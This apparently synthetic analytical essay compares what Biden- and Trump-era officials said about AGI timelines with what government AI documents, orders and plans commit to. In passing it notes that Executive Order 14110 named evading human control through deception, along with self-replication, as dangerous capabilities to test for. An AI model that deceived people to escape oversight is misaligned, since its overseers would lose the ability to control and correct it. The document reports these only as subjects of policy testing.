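# What officials say about AGI timelines and what government documents say

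## AGI timelines, official documents and officials' statements

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do. Speakers differ on the threshold, and much more on when a system will reach it. Since 2023, governments have issued strategies, orders and laws about AI, and some of the people who worked on them have talked publicly about how soon AGI may come. Their statements differ from the documents. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, formerly the special adviser on AI in Joseph Biden's White House, told Ezra Klein in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that he expected systems more or less fitting the term within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", which runs to January 2029. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in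 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued a little over four months earlier, gave the national security agencies Biden's instructions on AI but did not mention AGI or say when it might arrive.

*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the memorandum as by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind up to then. Given that scope, officials may have believed something they would not sign. But Buchanan's statement and the memorandum may also have been about different things, or his view may have hardened after he left the job. Distinguishing between these explanations requires first settling what the words mean and what sort of evidence each statement is.

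### What the terms mean

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by experts including representatives from 30 nations, says that AGI has no universal definition. The term typically refers to a possible future AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The report warns against confusing AGI with general-purpose AI, which means models and systems that can do a wide range of different tasks. Several of these already existed when the report was written. The warning is useful for reading government texts, which often use "general-purpose" without implying anything about AGI.

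Narrower definitions of AGI use different criteria. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a paper that collects such definitions, also cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI's systems count as AGI only when they can generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require AGI to at least match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They tested AI models against this standard with the kind of test batteries that psychologists use on people. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57 percent, where 100 means AGI.

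The choice of definition can by itself decide whether AGI has already arrived. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that the generative systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The same systems were judged against five families of definition. The claim held under the family that measures task performance and failed under three others. Under the economic family it remained undecided, because there wasn't enough evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are one person's judgment.

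*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, traces the term *transformative AI* to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 used it for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. More loosely, the term covers any AI with very large effects on the economy, society or security, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. For example, an AI that was excellent at breaking into computer networks but mediocre at much else might be transformative without being general.

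*Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds the best humans in virtually every field, a higher threshold than AGI. American documents now need careful reading because in September 2026 US agencies received instructions to use the name "Super Intelligence" for all artificial intelligence. The capitalised phrase in quotation marks is that federal label and does not indicate how capable a system is. *Frontier AI* is a relative term. The Biden White House used "frontier AI model" for a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance. Some systems will always meet that description, so an office can write about frontier AI whether it expects AGI in two years, in fifty, or never.

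A *timeline* is a belief about when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. People usually give it as a single year, but a set of probabilities by date conveys much more of the belief. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, and an even chance by 2047, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who held that forecast could truthfully tell one audience that such machines might be four years away and another that they were probably more than two decades away. Expectations have moved earlier since then, but people can still describe the same forecast in such different ways.

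The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same survey put the even-odds date for the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years later. They separate three events that forecasters often conflate: a system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; organisations use such systems widely; and the effects appear in productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. The gap may well be shorter for AI, since software spreads almost at once and a capable enough system could help with its own deployment. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

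### Two speakers, one sentence

Take two invented officials, Ames and Brandt, who each tell an interviewer in 2025 that AGI could be here in a few years.

Ames thinks there is a 70 percent chance that by the end of 2028 a system will exist, perhaps only in a laboratory, that can match a well-educated adult at almost any cognitive task. Brandt gives a 15 percent chance that by then businesses everywhere will use such systems, and that the systems will do most of the paid work people now do at a computer. Brandt's job is to prepare for bad surprises, and 15 percent is high enough to prepare for, so Brandt talks about it in much the same tone as Ames.

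Nobody knows yet whether Ames and Brandt agree, although a newspaper would report that they do. Ames gives a 70 percent chance that the system will exist, and Brandt gives a 15 percent chance that it will also have taken over most office work. One person could hold both forecasts, because Brandt's event can happen only after Ames's. If Brandt also gave Ames's event a 70 percent chance, the two would differ only in what they call AGI. If Brandt gave it 20 percent, they would disagree widely despite having used the same sentence.

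The same mistake is possible when comparing a person's statement with a document. Suppose Ames, after giving that interview, helps write a strategy that contains the sentence "widespread automation of office work is unlikely before 2029". A critic could quote the interview against the strategy and wrongly accuse Ames of inconsistency.

Clearer definitions will not remove all disagreement about timelines. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

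### Four kinds of evidence

*Official documents* are texts issued in a government's name, such as strategies, executive orders, memoranda and laws. Before a strategy or an order is published, it goes through clearance, in which agencies, lawyers and senior staff approve or change the wording. The final text is good evidence of what a government was willing to commit itself to, but poor evidence of what any one person in it thought. A document can also mention AGI without giving a timeline. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and to send Congress a report by the end of January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. The section defines "artificial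 intelligence" and even "innovation ecosystem", but it does not define AGI or give a date by which Congress expects it. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 has a classified annex, and outsiders cannot know whether anything in it concerns timelines.

*Remarks made in office* include speeches, interviews, testimony and signed statements. The speaker still answers to a president or a minister and may be reading words that others have cleared, so a remark can differ little from an official document. On the day of the memorandum, Lael Brainard, then Biden's national economic adviser, published *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024) on the White House website. In it she called leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security "in coming years". The White House's official summary of the same date, *Biden-Harris Administration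 Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), uses the phrase "in the near future". Brainard's statement is as vague about timing as the summary, even though it carries one person's name.

*Post-office statements* are what former officials say publicly after leaving government. Former officials can speak more freely and with hindsight, but they tend to mix their current views with recollections of what they thought in office. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in the summer of 2025, more than six months after leaving office, that people must take very seriously the possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years. This is direct evidence of his view at that time. He also said that he had taken the possibility very seriously as national security adviser. That recollection may be accurate, but it is weaker evidence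 of his view in office than a note from 2023 would be.

*Private views* are those that outsiders learn of only through leaks, internal records or someone's recollection. An exchange on The Ezra Klein Show, about regulation rather than timelines, shows how unreliable recollection can be. Klein played Buchanan a clip of the investor Marc Andreessen describing a trip to Washington in May 2024. Andreessen said senior White House staff had announced that two or three large companies would make all AI, under direct government control, and that there would be no start-ups. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once but could not say whether it was on that occasion. He remembered Andreessen raising concerns about start-ups and competition, and listed measures the administration had taken to encourage competition. Without a record of the meeting, listeners can do little more than judge how plausible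 each account is.

Evidence of what officials privately believe about AGI timelines is scarce. Governments seldom publish the minutes and drafts in which such beliefs would appear, and reports of them often don't name the people who hold them. Klein, for example, told listeners that people from AI companies and from government had been contacting him to warn that AGI was two or three years away. So when a commentator writes that officials "privately" believe AGI is close, the evidence is nearly always a public statement by a former official. That statement may well match what the person believed in office, but this has to be argued separately.

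### When two statements really diverge

Two statements fully diverge when the same person or office makes different claims about the same capability, on the same date and with the same confidence. Few of the pairs people quote meet all four conditions.

Writers most often overlook the condition about who is speaking. Hundreds of people work in the White House, and a president who signs a memorandum does not thereby adopt the forecasts of every adviser who worked on it. Describing Washington in 2025, Sullivan spoke of brilliant people in the Pentagon who saw what was coming but worked inside institutions that were slow to act on it. He also said that most members of Congress had too little sense of urgency. If one adviser is alarmed and a government document is calm, they may reflect the views of different groups of people.

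Dates matter because the technology and opinions about it change. Discussing jobs, Buchanan told Klein that the trend was clearer in 2025 than in 2023 and 2024. Newer documents also succeed older ones, so anyone comparing a remark from late 2026 with American policy on AI and national security would need to consult the newer memorandum that Trump signed in June of that year, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

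Second-hand accounts of officials' forecasts tend to change the capability being forecast. Buchanan doubted that a system able to do almost any human cognitive task would arrive within about four years, but he expected "something like that." *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article published the same month in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. The paraphrase is fair, and Buchanan had used the term "transformative AI" himself in the interview. But it describes an effect instead of a capability, and its deadline is about a year later. A few more such changes would make the forecast hard to compare with government documents.

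Sullivan called the early arrival of powerful AI "a distinct possibility" but, when asked in effect whether it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, said no. He was describing a *planning assumption*, a possibility that governments prepare for without claiming it is the most likely outcome, as armies plan for wars they do not expect. A strategy built on such an assumption could require a great deal of preparation without including a forecast, and the absence of a forecast would not mean that anyone had hidden one.

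A document that gives no date for AGI does not contradict officials who give one. The omission counts as evidence only if there was good reason to expect a date, and people disagree about whether there was. One explanation for the omission is that officials did have beliefs about when AGI would arrive, but drafting and clearance removed them from the text. Another is that the documents and the officials' statements reflect the same uncertainty, but the documents cover preparations for several possible futures while officials talk about the one that worries them most. A third is that interviews, especially with former officials, are loose, selective and coloured by hindsight, so the documents are a better guide to what governments thought.

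## The Biden White House: what its documents and its advisers said

Joseph Biden's administration issued two main texts on advanced AI: an executive order in October 2023 and, a year later, the National Security Memorandum that the order had called for. Only a few lines in them discuss what AI might be able to do in future. Biden's advisers said much more, and the remarks they made while still in office are especially useful because they are closest in time to the documents.

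### The order and the memorandum

The opening section of Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the pace of progress at the time as a reason to act. The "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing", it said, compelled the United States to lead. The order comes closest to a forecast in an instruction to the Department of Energy, which had 270 days to plan and start building tools for checking whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats. The tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", but the order does not specify how far ahead that means.

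Other provisions of the order covered abilities that feature in many worries about AGI. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to report the results of their safety tests, including any on whether the model could replicate itself. The order defined the term as a large model, trained on broad data and usable for many purposes, that performs very well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. One of the order's three examples of such a task was escaping human control or oversight by deceiving people.

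Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty depended mainly on computing power. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any cluster of machines in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that maximum, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A rule like this works without a timeline because it applies whenever somebody trains a large enough model. Neither these rules nor the order's purpose, principles and definitions mention AGI, and the only future dates in them are deadlines for agencies.

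The White House memorandum of October 2024 comes closer to stating a view of the future. Its policy section says, "Predicting technological change with certainty is impossible", then adds that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". It lists these as better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger training datasets. Its nearest thing to a forecast is that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". An official could have accepted that sentence whether they put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 5 percent or 70 percent.

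The memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to test at least two frontier models before release, if the companies cooperated. The tests had to cover whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously and whether it could automate the development of other dangerous models. Many forecasts of early AGI depend on AI that helps build better AI, so whoever drafted this passage had at least considered that mechanism. But the passage refers to "current and near-future AI systems" and does not indicate when a model might pass such a test.

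The summary that the White House published for the press with the memorandum is slightly firmer than the memorandum itself. The summary says frontier advances "will have significant implications" for national security and foreign policy in the near future, while the memorandum's policy section uses "may" and "is likely". The firmer wording is not necessarily a prediction of AGI, since a technology can have significant implications well short of it.

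The annex is still classified. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), held the evening before the release, a senior official said it "primarily addresses adversary threats". Its main subject is therefore unlikely to be a forecast of American AGI, although an estimate of how quickly China might progress would fit the description.

### What officials said while in office

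On the same call, one official came close to a forecast, telling reporters that frontier AI was "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". Neither of the two officials, whose names the White House withheld, mentioned AGI, and none of the four reporters who asked questions raised it. The reporters asked about autonomous weapons, voluntary commitments by companies, the unreliability of commercial AI tools, export controls and banned uses. On unreliable tools, an official said the government was still at the stage of pilots and experiments. That caution was about the systems of 2024 and does not show that the official doubted those of 2027.

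The fullest in-office statement came the next morning. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (APNSA abbreviates the national security adviser's formal title), presented the memorandum at the National Defense University in Washington. He said that a given application of AI could look fundamentally different "six weeks from now", and that little was known about what would come next. For four years he had asked scientists, investors, heads of AI companies and civil society groups what to expect, and their answers had diverged. Some experts thought that capabilities would keep growing exponentially and that this could happen fast, "well within this decade". Others thought that progress had levelled off or soon would, and that the important work was applying existing capabilities.

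Sullivan did not choose between them. He called the degree of uncertainty unprecedented and said the government had to prepare for every possibility of "where AI is headed in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". He gave no odds and did not use the term AGI. He also repeated a favourite line of Biden's, that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty. That line gives a time frame, but it is about technology in general.

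This speech weakens the idea that officials kept short timelines out of public view. Sullivan's staff had helped produce the memorandum, and when he explained it on the day it came out, he mentioned the possibility of very rapid progress before 2030. The White House posted the speech on its website. Sullivan did not give a forecast of his own, and he may not have had one.

The Axios column *Behind the Curtain* gave a much more alarming account of Sullivan's views in January 2025, after he phoned with three days left in the job. According to the column, he warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America won the race to develop it. That warning is Axios's paraphrase, as are the reference to "God-like powers" and a passage, introduced as a distillation of Sullivan's views, about a technology that many believe will be smarter than humans.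 His quoted words are more restrained. He said failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", and named the spread of lethal weapons, lost jobs and misinformation. He added that he was not "an AI doomer".

He gives no date for AGI in the quoted words. Even the paraphrase is about when choices will matter, not when AGI will arrive. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 could still say that the next few years would be decisive, if they thought early rules and an early lead would last.

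Axios did report a difference between what Biden's senior officials said in public and in private. It wrote that officials talked publicly about ethics and jobs, but in background conversations were unusually blunt that every decision served to keep China from getting ahead. This account is second-hand and the officials are unnamed, but it shows that journalists with good access were looking for such differences, and the one they reported concerned motives.

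### Buchanan's forecast and Klein's headline

The Ezra Klein Show released its interview with Ben Buchanan on 4 March 2025, six weeks after the Biden administration ended. Buchanan said he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems". He did not love the term artificial general intelligence, but he thought it would fit "in the next couple of years", which would mean by early 2027. He then mentioned Trump's presidency, which would extend the window to January 2029.

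Buchanan's forecast became weaker when Klein asked what these systems would be able to do. Buchanan gave what he called the canonical definition of AGI, which covers almost any cognitive task, and said he did not know that "we'll quite see that in the next four years or so". He did expect a system of remarkable breadth that would in some cases exceed human abilities, more or less regardless of the field. Klein paraphrased this as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Buchanan agreed, but added "or key parts of" such jobs.

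Within a few minutes, he said both that the term AGI would soon fit and that AGI by its usual definition might not arrive in four years. The two answers are consistent if he used the term loosely the first time and strictly the second, which is the natural reading given how often he complained about the term. The first answer is far easier to quote, but on its own it looks like a forecast that AGI in the strict sense would arrive soon, which he went on to doubt.

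The episode's headline, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, goes further still. Its "government" is one former adviser to an administration that had already left power, and "knows" replaces "I think", "quite likely" and "I don't know". The headline also drops the qualification Buchanan had attached to the term AGI. The written description of the episode opens with the claim that a system able to beat humans at almost any cognitive task "is arriving in just a couple of years", which it attributes to people in AI companies, researchers and former White House officials. Buchanan did not say this, though it may be a fair account of what other people had told Klein, who said in his introduction that he thought they were right. The description is more accurate further down, where Buchanan expects AGI "or something like AGI".

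Buchanan also told The Ezra Klein Show that the "trend lines" had looked very clear from the White House. He said AI companies had seldom lobbied him for particular policies but had kept telling him that the technology was "coming much sooner than you think". This is evidence of what officials heard, but not of how much they believed. The companies also had their own reasons to want the government's attention.

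In March 2025, Buchanan said that the administration had been building a foundation for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office". The remark can't show what he expected in 2023, because he made it after Biden had left office in January 2025. When Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, he was running for a second term that would have lasted until January 2029. An adviser who thought then that AGI would not come during Biden's time in office might have meant the next fifteen months or the next five years.

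### Sullivan and Chhabra after leaving office

Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, interviewed Sullivan about a week after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. (*Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, a repost of the episode by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, dates the interview to August.) Labenz asked how "AGI-pilled" Sullivan was, meaning how soon he expected powerful AI and how powerful he expected it to be. Sullivan called it a distinct possibility but not a certainty, even by 2030, because very clever people disagreed about it. He had given the same reason at the National Defense University.

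His answer is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. Someone who gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2030 could also deny that it was certain, and "distinct possibility" might mean 10 percent or 40. Labenz did not press him for a number.

Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he had read *AI 2027*, sent it to many people and phoned some of them to ask how accurate it was. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and progress then accelerating sharply. Several technologists called it entirely credible and others less so. Sullivan would not deny that it could happen in 2027, but he found ideas such as AI repeatedly improving itself hard to grasp, and he preferred to work on concrete risks such as cyberattacks and job losses. His opinion that summer rested partly on *AI 2027*, which came out after he left office, but his position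 had hardly changed since the memorandum appeared.

Sullivan's position had not changed much by February 2026 either. In a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he discussed a *Foreign Affairs* article he had written with Tal Feldman, which sets out eight scenarios for AI and competition with China. He described the first as a world in which "we are just a short time away from a true super intelligence". He was answering a "what if" question rather than giving his own forecast, and he attributed the belief to others, including the heads of major American AI companies. When asked whether language models alone could lead to capable robots, a related technical dispute, he said he was in no position to judge between the two sides and that the United States should bet on both. He took much the same position in office, soon after leaving and a year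 later, which makes his claim to have held it as national security adviser easier to believe.

Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council staff, gave a firmer forecast. By then he was head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded on 4 September 2025, he said, "We [Anthropic] still think you'll see transformative capabilities over the next three years." He added that if people believed such capabilities were more likely than not, or 60 or 70 percent likely, the consequences for strategy would be significant. He gave those odds as a hypothetical, not as a forecast.

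The host, Jordan Schneider, asked how much a small probability of such futures, perhaps a few percent or a little over ten, had influenced policy. Chhabra responded by talking about Anthropic's current coding tools and the falling cost of cyberattacks, but didn't discuss the Biden years. Later he told ChinaTalk that views on where language models were heading had been a big focus when the administration restricted chip sales to China in 2022, although weapons design was easier for people to understand. That suggests some officials had expectations about AI that the simplest public explanation left out, but he gave no date or probability for those expectations.

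Chhabra works for Anthropic, which benefits if governments expect powerful AI soon. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast episode from the summer of 2026, he described part of his job as preparing policymakers for what the company saw coming. Sasha Baker, a former senior Pentagon official under Biden, appeared with him as his counterpart at OpenAI. Such people may be unusually well informed, and their forecasts may be right, but those forecasts are also their companies' forecasts. Klein had invited Buchanan partly because he did not work for an AI company.

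### The statements beside the texts

Other officials who worked on the administration's AI policy may have held different views from Buchanan, Sullivan and Chhabra. They include Gina Raimondo at the Commerce Department, Arati Prabhakar at the White House science office and Anne Neuberger, who handled cyber and emerging technology for Sullivan.

| Speaker | Date | In or out of office | Capability | Horizon | Confidence | Nearest official wording |
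|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed official, White House press call | 23 October 2024 | In | Frontier AI that shapes competition between states | None given | "Poised to" | Summary: implications "in the near future" |
| Sullivan | 24 October 2024 | In | Continued exponential growth in capabilities | "Well within this decade" | One of two expert views; no odds | Memorandum: certainty in prediction "is impossible" |
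| Brainard | 24 October 2024 | In | None forecast; she spoke of leadership in the most advanced models | "In coming years" | Not a forecast | Summary: "in the near future" |
| Sullivan, Axios | January 2025 | In | AI with catastrophic potential | "Next few years", in Axios's paraphrase | A warning; no odds | Memorandum: misused AI "could threaten" national security |
| Buchanan, The Ezra Klein Show | 4 March 2025 | Out | "Extraordinarily capable" systems | A couple of years, or by January 2029 | "Quite likely" | Memorandum: AI "may continue" to become more powerful |
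| Buchanan, The Ezra Klein Show | 4 March 2025 | Out | Almost any human cognitive task | About four years | Doubtful | None |
| Sullivan, The Cognitive Revolution | Summer 2025 | Out | Transformative, powerful AI | A couple of years | "Distinct possibility"; not certain by 2030 | Memorandum: certainty in prediction "is impossible" |
| Chhabra, ChinaTalk | 4 September 2025 | Out, at Anthropic | "Transformative capabilities" | Three years | Expected; odds only conditional | Memorandum: AI "may continue" to become more powerful |
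| Sullivan, PBS | 9 February 2026 | Out | Superintelligence | "A short time away" | One of eight scenarios | None |

No pair in the table has the same speaker, capability, date and confidence, the four conditions for a full divergence. Buchanan's first forecast and the memorandum come closest. He was Biden's AI adviser and told Klein what "we" had tried to do in the memorandum, and the "extraordinarily capable" systems he forecast are similar to its "more powerful and general-purpose" ones. But his "quite likely" is much more confident than the memorandum's "may".

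But the memorandum went out under the president's signature, and the interview came more than four months later. In between, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that attracted attention in Washington, and OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that Klein said could match in minutes what his own researchers produced in days. Buchanan could have moved from "may" to "quite likely" because he watched the technology advance, even if nobody had edited his views out of the memorandum. A forecast he wrote in 2024 would largely settle which explanation is right. Such papers may well exist, since Sullivan told PBS that staff had regularly sent him memos about DeepSeek long before its models became famous.

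The comparison between Sullivan and the memorandum has the best evidence, because he spoke about the same subject on the day it was released. The two agree that rapid progress is possible, and neither predicts it. Chhabra's forecast is more confident than the memorandum's wording, but it came more than ten months later and on behalf of a company.

The former advisers also differ from one another. Buchanan thought extraordinarily capable systems quite likely by January 2029, while Sullivan called powerful AI only a distinct possibility. The memorandum contains no White House forecast, and including one would have required choosing between such views.

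## The Trump White House: the AI Action Plan, officials' remarks and the "Super Intelligence" order

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he replaced it with *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Biden's advisers had tended to sound more expectant about powerful AI than the memorandum they worked on. In the first year of Trump's second term, the advisers who spoke most about the subject dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon, and the administration's main document did not contradict them. Yet by October 2026 federal agencies were using the term "Super Intelligence" on their websites. Officials' views were mixed throughout, so the change in vocabulary does not show that the administration went from disbelief to certainty.

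### The AI Action Plan

The White House set out the administration's AI policy on 23 July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Ford (2025) summarised the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. Three people signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

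The plan does not mention AGI or give a date by which AI will reach any level of ability. It opens with a quotation from Trump about "transformative technologies such as artificial intelligence" and about breakthroughs that "have the potential to reshape the global balance of power". The introduction then promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". This passage describes AI's potential and is as consistent with expecting the renaissance in 2060 as in 2030. A reader could still take it as a forecast of transformative AI, because Karnofsky used the industrial revolution as a yardstick when he defined that term.

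Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio called the plan "our roadmap to victory" in a race that is "America's to win". This race has no set end point. People who expect AGI soon often talk about a different race, to build AGI first, which would end when somebody did. According to the plan's introduction, the benefits will go to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem". In the press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio described the aim as a world that "continues to run on American technology". A government could pursue that aim for decades, much as countries compete to sell aircraft, without any opinion on when AGI will arrive.

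The plan comes closest to a forecast in its warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", for example in cyberattacks and the development of biological or nuclear weapons. It assigns the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, to test models for such risks in partnership with their developers. The plan also says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and recommends research on how to understand and control them.

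Biden's White House had also hedged with "may" in its memorandum, and had written "in the near future" in the press summary. The two administrations talked about AI safety in opposite ways, but used nearly interchangeable phrases about when AI would become dangerous. Readers can learn very little from such loose wording about what either set of officials expected.

The plan's introduction promises that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work", not by replacing it. This is a political promise, like Sacks's statement in the press release that "we must center American workers", and anyone who doesn't read the talk of a renaissance as a forecast shouldn't read this as one either. If it were a forecast, it would count against early AGI on some definitions. OpenAI's definition requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it's hard to see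 how such systems would only complement workers.

### Vance, Sacks and Krishnan

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also warned against regulation that might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a Platformer newsletter column from spring 2026. He suggested that AI companies asking for rules might simply want to crush future competitors.

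Platformer treats Vance's speech as a sign that Trump's officials thought fears about AI's capabilities were greatly exaggerated. That may be right, but the speech doesn't prove it. Someone who expected AGI by 2027 and feared above all that China would build it first could have opposed safety rules just as firmly. Vance's phrase "taking off" also suggests that he didn't think the technology had stalled.

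Vance's remarks that May make him even harder to classify. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, the scenario that Sullivan was also passing around that year. Douthat asked whether the government could call a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Having read the scenario doesn't mean he believes it, but his tone differed from that of his Paris speech just three months earlier.

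The plan cites the Paris speech, and both oppose heavy regulation. Neither gives a timeline for AGI.

Sacks was more direct. On 9 August 2025, 17 days after the plan came out with his name on it, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". ("Doomer" is a dismissive term for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) Much of the post, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes at length, is about market structure. He said that five major American companies were competing on frontier models without a monopoly, and that open-source models, which anybody can download and adapt, offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. Sacks expected many specialised applications instead of "a single superintelligence capturing all the value".

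Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that they could not choose their own goals. He said people had to supply the context, prompt the model heavily, check the output and repeat the process.

These observations are evidence against a scenario in which one company's system gets far ahead of all the others, but they are much weaker evidence against early AGI. Five companies could be level with one another and all be two years from AGI, and hard competition might bring it sooner. The usual definition of AGI also doesn't require a system to choose its own goals, so a system that waits for instructions could meet it. Sacks's point about checking is stronger, because a worker whose every product needs several rounds of correction is not doing the job. But he was describing the models available in August 2025, so we can't infer from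 this what he expected of models in 2028.

Sacks wrote that "the AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," and he limited other points with "so far" and "right now". People who quote his four words about doomers tend to leave out these qualifications, which makes him sound more certain than he was. The headline on Buchanan's interview left out Buchanan's qualifications in the same way.

Sacks's public remarks also match the plan unusually closely. He signed the plan and spoke publicly about the same subject within three weeks, and he was in office both times. In both he treated AI as a powerful technology over which companies and countries compete, and in neither did he predict AGI, so nobody would have needed to edit a short timeline out of the plan because of him. That doesn't settle what everyone else who worked on it believed, since a sceptic and a believer could equally accept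 a text that leaves AGI out. One of those others was Dean Ball, who has since given his own account of the writing.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further than Sacks and said imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Published accounts date the remark differently, so it is unclear whether he first made it in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 had just disappointed many people who expected a larger advance, or later that year. The date matters because if Krishnan was reacting to GPT-5 in the same days as Sacks, their two remarks together are not much better evidence of settled opinion in the White House than either would be alone. A remark made some months later would suggest that the view had lasted.

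"Imminent" is also vague, since it could mean "within 2025" or "by 2028". A disappointing summer could come close to refuting the first prediction, but no event in 2025 could refute the second, although a slow year would be a reason to lower its odds. Krishnan and Buchanan may have disagreed less than it seems, since Buchanan doubted that AGI in the strict sense would arrive within about four years.

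Sacks also described people who warn about AI as a "doomer industrial complex" engaged in "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". Sacks's remark suggests how he might have weighed other people's timelines, though neither remark is about dates. An official who regarded warnings like those Buchanan heard from AI companies as lobbying would have discounted them, and could have left the same meetings with a much longer timeline.

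### The change of tone in spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of companies a preview of a new model, Mythos. According to Platformer, Mythos was so good at developing exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws, that the government believed it posed national security risks. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. The National Security Agency was using the model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Officials were also discussing whether the government should review powerful models before release, a policy similar to the Biden one that Trump had ended.

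It is harder to say which officials had changed their minds. Platformer quotes four who had previously been dismissive: Vance, Sacks, Kratsios and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick had complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" when the AI Safety Institute was renamed. The column does not quote any of the four retracting anything. Its account of the review plan comes from the *New York Times*, which cited US officials who "declined to be identified". The most vivid descriptions of the change, such as "mild panic", are the columnist's own. The columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, the company at the centre of the story.

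Sacks may not have changed his mind. He had recently left his job as AI adviser to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and an administration's tone can change when a prominent sceptic leaves a post, even if nobody's views have changed.

The public record is firmer evidence than the anonymous officials' remarks. Google, Microsoft and xAI announced that they would give the government early access to their models, which CAISI would review. On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames the technology as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. So the White House had plainly come to take at least one danger more seriously.

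Even so, the reversal was smaller than it looks from comparing Mythos with the Paris speech. The Action Plan already included a request that CAISI test frontier models for cyber risks together with the companies that made them. In 2025, that paragraph was a better guide to what was coming than the speeches were.

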